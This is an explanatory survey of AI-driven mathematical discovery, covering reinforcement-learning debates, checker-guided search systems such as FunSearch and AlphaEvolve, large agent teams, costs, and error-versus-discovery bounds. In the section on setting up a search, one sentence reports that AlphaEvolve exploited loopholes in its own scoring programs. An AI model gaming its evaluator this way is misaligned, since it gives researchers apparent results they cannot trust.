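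Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. A wrong argument can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one test, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems. They concluded that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

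Several papers support them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model that had learned from programs with only one level of composition produced no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 tasks that needed two levels. Reinforcement learning did not teach it to combine the steps.

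*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), however, cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend the range of problems a model could solve. In the paper's own experiments on five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points relative to the base models, while the paper's method raised it by 9.8. In each round, that method adds a teacher model's worked solutions for 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, so reinforcement learning alone did not produce the gain. This fits a finding by Yue and colleagues that training on a stronger model's solutions extends a model's range.

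Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. A model may already solve a problem occasionally, it may have the necessary skills but be unable to combine them, or it may lack the skills. Reinforcement learning can amplify the occasional successes in the first case, but the other two cases need different training. In tests on three small models, mastering the separate skills did not guarantee that reinforcement learning could teach the combination.

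Qu's view seems the most reasonable, and the dispute matters less for unexpected solutions than it might seem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts, so whether a model "already" has a solution depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, it will succeed more than once in three attempts. Training would then have made a very rare proof common without adding any new steps. The models in these experiments were also small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the models behind the recent proofs.

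### Long shots and inherited beliefs

Models can also try approaches that will probably fail, because each attempt takes them little time. Suppose an approach has a 1% chance of working on each of 500 open problems. Trying it on all of them would solve about five, but a mathematician who needed three months per problem would take 125 years.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Terence Tao and three other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, on 67 problems over a few months. The system slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, said an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but the team took a day or two, even though they weren't experts in many of the fields. Tao warned that models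 in general have "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

A model's training text also contains people's beliefs about which problems are hopeless. Text that states a famous open problem usually goes on to describe its history and partial results, so a model is likely to do the same instead of attempting a proof. In two of the ten additional runs on Erdős problem 1196, for example, the model ended by calling the conjecture plausible.

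OpenAI tried to counter this when it used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that in a network of dots joined by lines, one can choose loops that together cover every line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, since every edge belongs to two faces. The conjecture excludes networks in which one line is the only link between two parts, because a loop that crossed it could not get back.

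According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt included instructions not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, to spend at least eight hours on it before "even thinking of returning or giving up", and to divide the work among up to 64 agents. The proof was short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which keeps it unsolved. He expects models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

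It is unclear how much the encouragement helped. The prompt also provided many agents and a lot of time, and the article mentions no run without the encouraging words. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that AlphaEvolve also seemed to do better with phrases like "You can do this", but that his team didn't know why. Still, telling a model to keep working takes little effort, and a run that stops after summarising the literature cannot find a proof.

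### Why most outputs are alike

Language models' typical output is repetitive. Shen and colleagues collected 150 solutions to each research problem from three models. They measured variety with a score that estimates the number of distinct items in a set, counting similar items as less than one each. The 150 solutions amounted to about 6 distinct ones, or about 8 when the prompt asked for ideas from other fields. They cite many earlier papers on this repetition, including *Artificial Hivemind* (2025).

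Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a research idea in 300 separate calls and got the equivalent of about 56 distinct ideas. When the model generated all 300 in one call, and could take its earlier ideas into account, the number rose to 198. So the model could produce much more varied ideas, but separate calls tended to repeat the same ones.

Rare surprises are compatible with this, because studies of variety measure typical runs. Suppose a model takes an unusual and successful route once in 1,000 runs. Someone who runs it 20 times has a 2% chance of seeing that route, while a company that runs it 10,000 times will get about ten examples. If the company can check which runs succeeded, it will publish one of those and discard the rest, so the public sees the rare run.

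A model's outputs can also be similar to each other but different from the work of specialists. The ten additional runs on problem 1196 were much alike, yet at least some reached a proof that specialists had missed. In such cases, the model's habits are useful because they differ from those of specialists.

Artiles and colleagues tried to find ideas that researchers are unlikely to reach, instead of waiting for a model to produce them by chance. They trained one small model to score coherence, meaning how plausibly a set of ideas belongs in a single paper, and another to score availability, meaning how close the set is to the past work of any group of authors. Their program then ranked all 3.35 million sets of three ideas by (1 − β)C + βU, where C is coherence and U is unavailability, both on a common scale, and a higher β gives more weight to unavailability. They took the top 300 sets at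 β = 0.7 and had Claude turn each into a research proposal, which produced about 225 distinct ideas.

Variety is easy to get, since 300 random sets scored even higher, at 250. The quality of the ideas is harder to establish. Ten raters gave a sample of these proposals an average quality score of 4.03, the same as Claude's own, but they gave proposals based on random sets 3.75. A well-written proposal can apparently make almost any combination look reasonable.

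A stricter test used only papers from before 2025 to predict which combinations would appear in 2025. When the program ranked 1.14 million candidates by coherence alone, its top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 combined ideas that no earlier paper in the collection had brought together. At β = 0.4 the program found fewer combinations overall, 453, but 40 of them were new in this sense. At β = 0.9 it found none. The method can therefore predict new combinations to some extent, but the evidence is weakest for the ideas furthest from existing research. A single year may also be too short to judge those ideas, because the method was designed to pick ones that few people were likely to work on.

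### Recombination and new abstractions

All these mechanisms work with ideas that people already had. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) accepts that models can combine such ideas into new solutions, but treats it as an open question whether they can create new abstractions, such as zero, logarithms or groups. It cites an experiment by Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) in which GPT-2 did not come up with the concept of zero by itself but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

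Aenugu's main argument is that a model with plenty of computing power has less reason than a person to look for better concepts, because it can carry on for longer without them. People can hold only a few things in mind and get bored and frustrated, so they look for concepts that shorten the work. John Napier, for instance, complained about the tedium of long multiplications when he introduced logarithms, which replace multiplication with addition. In her account, a new abstraction is worth seeking when finding it and then solving the problem with it takes less effort than carrying on as before is expected to take. Aenugu doubts that larger models alone will change this, but she also notes that nobody has shown that boredom causes people to invent abstractions.

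The four documented cases fit her description so far, since their main tools all existed before a model used them. But the line between combining ideas and creating an abstraction is not sharp. One of Aenugu's examples is Descartes, who wrote that he would borrow the best of geometry and algebra and use each to correct the other's defects. His coordinate geometry began as a combination of two known subjects and became a new abstraction because later mathematicians found many uses for it. By that standard, it is too early to classify the methods in the recent proofs.

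## How search with an automatic checker finds rare solutions

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can be very useful if a program can pick out the right one, because the 999 failures then use only computing time, but it is nearly useless if a person has to read every attempt. Most of the systems described below rely on such a program. They differ in how they generate attempts and in what they carry over from one attempt to the next.

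### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts succeed 63% of the time and five thousand succeed 99% of the time.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success, and every attempt has to be checked. A program that takes one second per check can do 1,000 checks in about 17 minutes, while a referee who needs a day for each would take almost three years. Repeated sampling therefore suits problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find, provided the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer.

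The formula is exact for separate runs from the same prompt if p is the model's success rate on that problem, but not if p is an average over many problems. Suppose a model solves each problem in half of a set in 0.2% of attempts and can't solve the other half at all. The average is still 0.001, but a thousand attempts per problem solve only 43% of the set, and no number of attempts solves more than half.

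The formula also fails when attempts influence each other, for instance when the prompt contains earlier attempts or agents exchange messages. A good partial result can then help every later attempt, but a shared mistake can ruin them all. Systems that search for rare solutions usually let attempts influence each other despite this risk, because an attempt that starts from scratch can't build on earlier progress.

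### FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, was an early example. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on the cap set problem. The problem concerns points with n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. Three different points are in a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all equal or all different. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. With two coordinates there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. Nobody knows the exact maximum beyond six coordinates, and with eight there are far too many sets to try them all.

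The researchers first wrote a scoring function, which checks that a set is valid and counts its points. They also wrote a simple program that builds a set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. They left only the function that sets each point's priority to the model. At the start, this function gave every point the same priority.

In each round, FunSearch draws two priority functions from a pool of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by an empty function labelled version 2. The model, trained on a large body of code, fills in version 2. An evaluator runs the new function, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, and otherwise adds it to the pool with its score. The paper's results took about a million samples.

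A search like this can get stuck if slight variations on one good program take over the pool. FunSearch therefore divides the pool into "islands" that develop separately, and takes both programs in a prompt from the same island. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining islands. Within an island, it groups programs that score the same on every input, so that having many near-copies doesn't make a group more likely to be chosen. It also favours shorter programs.

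With eight coordinates, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 experiments found a set that large. At that rate, a team would have had a 44% chance of finding one in 20 experiments and would have needed about 80 for a 90% chance.

The model wrote programs instead of lists of points. Mathematical objects with a lot of structure can often be described by short programs, so there were fewer details to get right. People could also read the programs. In one for a related problem with 12 coordinates, the researchers noticed that the coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which let them search in higher dimensions. This raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 on a constant that describes how fast cap sets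 grow. The upper bound is still 2.756.

The same loop found a better rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's rule does this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise chooses a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that are unlikely to be filled. On simulated data with 100,000 items, it used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the common rule.

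### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the system that Tao and his colleagues used on 67 problems, is FunSearch's successor. FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change whole files of code in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of samples instead of FunSearch's millions, and that it benefits from stronger models, which FunSearch did not. Its prompts can include research papers, instructions and the results of earlier programs. Since a test can take hours, AlphaEvolve can try each program on easy cases first and drop it if it does badly.

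The larger change is that AlphaEvolve's programs often search for a solution, whereas FunSearch's programs described one. Each search program gets a fixed amount of time, say 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one call to the model can start a search through millions of candidates. Early in a run, the programs that score best tend to make large changes to the solution, and later ones tend to make fine adjustments.

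AlphaEvolve used this indirect approach to find its best-known result, a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Nobody had found a method that used fewer multiplications, worked for ordinary numbers and could also be applied to larger matrices cut into blocks. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that adjusts the numbers in a multiplication scheme step by step to reduce its error. The models changed the program over 15 rounds, including by adding random noise and a penalty that pulls the numbers towards whole and half numbers. The resulting program found a scheme with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers. The evaluator rounded the numbers to whole or half numbers, so the scheme is exact.

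The models wrote a better search program, using familiar techniques for each change, rather than writing down the 48 multiplications themselves. The gain is small for large matrices. It lowers the exponent only from 2.807 to 2.792, and OpenAI's later bound of 9/4 is far lower. But the previous record had stood for 56 years, although many people had tried to break it.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues describe the 67 problems in detail in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. For most problems they wanted one good object, such as a dense packing of 11 shapes, but for some they wanted a program that works for every size. One of these problems was to find small sets that contain a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates come from a finite number system. They scored each program on many large primes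 at once, so a trick that worked for only one prime would not help much. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a slightly smaller set than the best one known. Deep Think, another Google system, then proved the set's size, and a third, AlphaProof, formalised the proof in Lean.

On a related problem, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers simplified it by hand and got a better construction than AlphaEvolve's or any in the literature. They concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but took too much effort to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

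### Training during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change the prompt but not the model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) kept training the model on a single problem while it searched for a solution. The method works like reinforcement learning with a checker, except that nobody will use the trained model again. It doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else, or if most of its attempts fail, as long as one sets a record.

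Ordinary training aims for a high average score, which can be the wrong goal when trying to beat a record. Suppose the record is 0.95. One approach always scores 0.9, and another scores 1 on a tenth of attempts and 0 on the rest. The first has a much higher average, but only the second can break the record. The researchers therefore maximised the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the score and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. On this measure, the safe approach is ahead by 9.0 to 7.7 at β = 10, but the risky one is ahead by 27.7 to 27.0 at β = 30. A very high β made training unstable early on, so their program adjusts β during training.

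Each run had 50 rounds of 512 attempts. In each round, the program picked eight earlier solutions as starting points and made 64 attempts from each. It favoured solutions that had led to high scores and gave a bonus to those it had rarely used. A run cost about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download.

The researchers compared training during the search with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, and the benefit of training varied a lot. In a competition to write a fast program for a graphics chip, the best person's entry took 1,371 microseconds and the model's best independent attempt took 5,390. With training during the search, the model produced a program that took 1,161. The competition's organisers wrote that this program's strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but better executed, so its speed was more surprising than its method.

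Training made less difference on a problem that Erdős posed in 1955. The numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two equal groups, and each number in one group is subtracted from each number in the other. The goal is to choose the groups so that the most frequent difference occurs as few times as possible. For large n, it occurred 0.380927n times in the best split known before AlphaEvolve, which lowered this to 0.380924n. Independent sampling alone, with 25,600 attempts by a model that anyone can download, beat AlphaEvolve's result by reaching 0.380906n, and training lowered this to 0.380876n.

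The paper reports every problem the researchers attempted, including those on which they set no record. In a second graphics-chip competition, their program did not significantly beat the best human entry. They also set no record on the second of two "autocorrelation" problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. Both problems are about the sum of two numbers drawn independently from the same distribution. In the first, the numbers come from an interval of length ½, and the goal is to make the peak of the sum's distribution as low as possible. In the second, the goal is to make the sum's distribution as flat as possible, and a score of 1 would be perfectly flat.

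Other systems have since improved several of AlphaEvolve's records. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) lists a further small improvement by the company Together AI on Erdős's problem. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes agents that raised the second autocorrelation record by building on each other's published solutions. For 4-by-4 matrices, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) then cut the additions and other simple operations from 315 to 204. The number of multiplications is still 48, although a method with 47 is known for number systems where 1 + 1 = 0.

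| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's differences (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380871 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.5097 | 1.5032 | 1.5029 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices | 49 | 48, with complex numbers | 48, without them |

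Most of these gains are tiny. An improvement in the fifth decimal place proves that the old solution was not the best possible, but it may involve no new idea. The step functions that produce these values can be more interesting. For Erdős's problem, AlphaEvolve found a symmetric function with 95 steps, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues found an asymmetric one with 600.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

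These methods need a score that improves gradually. An unfinished proof has no obvious score, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope. Large teams of agents offer another way to search for a proof. The largest documented example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it develops a singularity, where the speed of the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Solving A or B requires a proof that the flow stays smooth, and solving C or D requires a proof that it can break down.

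According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the Clay Institute's problems had been solved. It gave all the institute's open problems, and a few others, to groups of agents running on an unreleased model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages within their own group.

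OpenAI gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so the search as a whole didn't depend on a guess about the answer. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and included them in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts.

People also changed the course of the run. One group of nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and had proved that solutions to these equations can develop a singularity. The researchers then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and switched to a newer version of the model when it became available.

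The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents working at once. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, the group proved that the flow can break down. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, roughly the length of a million novels. All the problems together took about 300 billion tokens.

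The proof built on an existing idea. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to combine infinitely many smooth layers of flow into one flow that develops a singularity. The external force that drives the fluid was smooth in each layer but not in the combination, and the Clay problem requires it to be smooth. The agents built a combination in which the force is smooth. People dispute who deserves credit for the result.

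Versions C and D allow a force, so the proof settles the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. But most experts usually leave the force out, as Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* points out, and it is unclear whether the method can work without it. So it is still unknown whether a fluid can develop a singularity on its own.

OpenAI's account shows that a team of this size can solve a very hard problem, but not that the team needs to be this large. OpenAI doesn't describe any comparison runs with fewer agents, without the exchange of findings, or with the same model throughout. The Euler proof used only about a hundredth as many agents.

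### What a solution costs

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the Navier–Stokes work cost several million dollars. A month earlier, the company had published ten results that cost far less. An early version of its model Astra produced them, on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. One result disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes about when an algebraic structure built from a group determines the group.

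OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, at the prices for its model Sol. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but "total" more naturally suggests roughly $2,000 for all ten, or an average of $200 each.

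Either way, the figure seems to cover only the tokens that led to the ten solutions. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent a lot on each (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). As Willison noted, OpenAI did not say how many. If it had spent $200 on each of 500 problems and solved ten, each solution would have cost $10,000. Someone who wants to try this on their own problem needs to know the cost including failed attempts, because they can't tell in advance whether the model will solve it.

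Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, later gave the ten problems to the company's model Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. Within a day he had solutions to five, and he thought only one used essentially the same argument as Astra's. So a model that was already available could solve half of the problems once someone had picked them out. This shows the value of knowing which problems are ready to be solved, and finding that out was part of what OpenAI had paid for.

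### Setting up a search

Anyone who sets up such a search has to decide what to score, how many attempts to make, how to keep the attempts varied and when to stop.

A useful score distinguishes between failures. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that every one touches all the others. An obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, but then a near miss scores no better than a complete failure. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which improves as they move closer together. Novikov and colleagues found that adding a second score often improved results even on the score they cared about, perhaps because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied examples. Any score can have loopholes, and AlphaEvolve found some in its own scoring programs.

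The number of attempts depends on their price as well as on p. On the first autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall, and it beat the record in the literature for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions, however many times they ran it. They also found that running more searches in parallel gave a result sooner but used more calls in total, so parallel search makes sense when time matters more than money.

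Mixing models is one way to vary the attempts. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used weaker ones, possibly because the weaker models produced other approaches. A search can also mix starting points so that it doesn't depend on one kind. An attempt that starts from the best solution so far can refine it but will probably keep its basic approach, while an attempt that starts from nothing may find a better approach but fail to develop it.

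Advice can help more than extra attempts. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a type of small set in a plane of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out roughly q log q points. They then repeated the experiment, adding only the hint that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately did better and eventually found several sets of that size. People who knew the subject of a problem also got much better results from the system than people who did not.

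According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), an evolutionary search can end when the score reaches a threshold set in advance or when people step in to study the programs. Stepping in early can help, as it did when the FunSearch researchers noticed the symmetry and restarted the search with it. A search that finds nothing can also be informative. Tao, quoted by Google DeepMind (2026), said that mathematicians can now quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition about where to look for a proof.

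When the checker only accepts or rejects, there is no rising score to watch, but the pass@k formula can still help decide whether to keep sampling. If k independent attempts have all failed, p is probably below 3/k, because at p = 3/k there would have been a 95% chance of at least one success. After 5,000 failures, p is probably below 0.0006. Another 500 attempts would then have at most about a 26% chance of success, and no chance if the model cannot solve the problem. Changing the prompt, the model or the problem usually makes more sense at that point than continuing to sample.

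## How often unexpected results are right, and why errors come with them

A model that only repeated its training text would add no mistakes of its own, but it would never produce a new solution. To do that, it has to output statements it hasn't seen, and most such statements are false. Theorists have derived exact limits from this connection, but only under strong assumptions. Assessors can get more useful numbers from studies that ran models on a known set of problems and counted the right answers.

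### Facts seen once

Suppose a training text consists of 20 sentences, each giving one writer's birthplace. Four famous writers appear in six, four, three and two of them, and five obscure writers appear in one each. The missing mass is the probability that the next sentence from the same source is about a writer who hasn't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of sentences whose fact appears only once, here 5/20 or 25%. Removing each sentence in turn shows why, because in five of the 20 cases the other 19 sentences don't contain its fact.

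Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this estimate to prove that calibrated models, whose probabilities match the source's on average, must produce false statements at some minimum rate. If a calibrated model gives 100 statements a probability of 0.1% each, those statements together make up 10% of what the source produces. The birthplaces the model has seen make up only about 75% of the source, so it must give roughly 25% of its probability to unseen statements. If the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, nearly all of that 25% goes to false statements, because each writer was born in only one of thousands of possible places.

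Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give the bound in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

f(H) ≥ μ̂ − CE − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N).

Here f(H) is the probability that the model outputs a false statement, and μ̂ is the number of facts that appear only once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, N. CE is the calibration error, which lies between 0 and 1, and m measures how far false statements outnumber true ones. With a million documents and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.005, and the term before it is negligible if m is 20 or more. So if a quarter of the documents state such a fact and the calibration error is 0.05, at least about 19% of the model's outputs are false.

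The proof assumes that each document contains one statement, that every statement in the training data is true, and that there are exponentially more false statements than true ones. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability in the source. This last assumption is reasonable for birthplaces but fails for facts that follow from rules, which Kalai and Vempala call systematic facts. For example, a model can learn that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that pair of numbers. Mathematics is systematic, so the bound does not set a minimum rate of false proofs.

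Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that a badly calibrated model usually still hallucinates, even though subtracting CE lowers the bound. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model has to innovate to hallucinate, because everything in the training data is assumed to be true. The converse nearly holds too. If the source contains at most K facts and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then each is true with a probability of at most K divided by the number of unseen statements. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, that is at most one in a million. So a model that innovates at all almost certainly gives some probability to false statements, whether or not it is calibrated.

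Without the assumption about equal expected probabilities, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes empty once the training text is large enough, so it doesn't rule out that more text would cure the problem. Das and Srivastava prove without that assumption that more text alone can't cure it as long as the model innovates.

### The price of a discovery

These assumptions also rule out discovery. If every unseen statement has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, a model that outputs unseen statements will be right about one time in a million, however good it is. But in real science, existing knowledge makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. A chemical formula that resembles those of known stable materials is a better guess than a random list of elements.

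Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide the unseen statements in two. On a small frontier, each statement has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. The vast remainder is still almost entirely false. They write γ for the average probability of truth on the frontier, weighted by how often the model outputs each statement. The expected ratio of discoveries to false statements on the frontier is then

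γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5, a model makes one false statement for each discovery. At γ = 0.1 it makes nine, and at γ = 0.01 it makes 99.

This exchange rate is little more than a definition of γ, but it helps distinguish two ways of getting fewer errors. A better model can pick the more probable statements on the frontier, which raises γ, though never above β. Or the user can ask easier questions, so that the training data nearly settle the statements on the frontier, which reduces both errors and surprises. A user who wants ideas that specialists consider unlikely will get a low γ, unless the specialists are wrong about what is likely.

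The once-seen facts then set a ceiling on discovery. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected probability that an output is a discovery is at most

β(μ̂ + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N)).

The reasoning is the same as for false statements. If the training data repeat every fact many times, the source probably has little left that the model hasn't seen, and a calibrated model will rarely output anything new. The share of outputs that are discoveries also has a floor. For a perfectly calibrated model and a very large training set, it is about α(1 − ρ)μ̂, where ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. With μ̂ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 10% of outputs would be discoveries.

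Both limits concern facts that would eventually appear if the same source kept producing text. This description fits a database of materials that grows every year, but it is doubtful whether it fits the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which contradicted what the existing literature suggested.

### Experiments on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the link between once-seen facts and discovery by training two publicly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the first task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal's geometry, and had to name the exact material. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the second task, the model received a 200-letter stretch of DNA and had to find the single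 edit that changes its activity in three cell types by given amounts.

The researchers varied the share of once-seen examples from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while keeping the number of examples the same. For materials, an example counted as once-seen if no other training example used the same set of elements. For DNA, it counted if no other training sequence overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. Each model first learned to answer directly, then learned from worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

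In both tasks, both models found more of the test answers as the share of once-seen training examples rose, whether they had one attempt or 16. The effect was moderate. With 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b named 21.3% of the test materials when no training examples were once-seen, 22.5% when half were, and 27.8% when all were. More reasoning at test time raised all the scores, but the trend remained.

Having more once-seen examples increased discovery even when the training sets were no more varied. The researchers tested this with training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements, changing only how many of those combinations appeared once. The effect did not carry over from one science to another by itself. Models trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, whatever share of the DNA sequences appeared only once.

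The effect disappeared when gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage materials data three or five times instead of once. Its discovery rate then stayed roughly flat as the once-seen share rose. The extra passes raised the rate when few examples were once-seen, but a single pass gave the highest rate when most were. Calibration error had also grown with the once-seen share, as one would expect from the bounds. But repetition also makes a model memorise its examples, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

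Errors accompany discoveries, but more discoveries do not always mean more errors. When the test materials came from the same copy of the database as the training data, discoveries and false answers rose together. On the later materials, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were unseen whatever the training set, so that share could hardly rise. Training on more once-seen examples instead turned some of the false answers into discoveries.

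The experiments support the general idea better than they support the exact bounds. Nobody has a good way to estimate α and β, and γ lies between them, so the formulas can't predict how many of a model's ideas will be right. The scoring also counted only the recorded answer. A model got no credit for proposing a different material with all the desired properties, so some of the "false" answers may have been good. In the theory, a once-seen fact is a single statement, but in the experiment it is a set of elements, which can form several materials.

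### 700 Erdős problems

An assessor who can't calculate γ can still look at how often comparable outputs have been right. The most informative study is a year old, but it reports its failures with unusual candor. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, an agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. One part of the agent writes a solution, another checks it, and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the agent reaches a limit. All three work in ordinary mathematical prose, so the checker is also a language model.

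Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, could not grade 12 of them clearly, for example because the question was open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically right, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
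| Right as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Nine of the 13 were already in the literature. The other four seemed new, although the team had at one stage counted nine as new. Two settled only one part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

In this run, almost a third of the graded answers were mathematically correct, 6.5% answered the question, and 2% were also new. The agent found something new on 0.6% of the problems it tried. Someone deciding whether to believe an approved answer should start from 6.5%, while someone planning to run the agent on another list of problems should expect a usable answer on about 2% of them.

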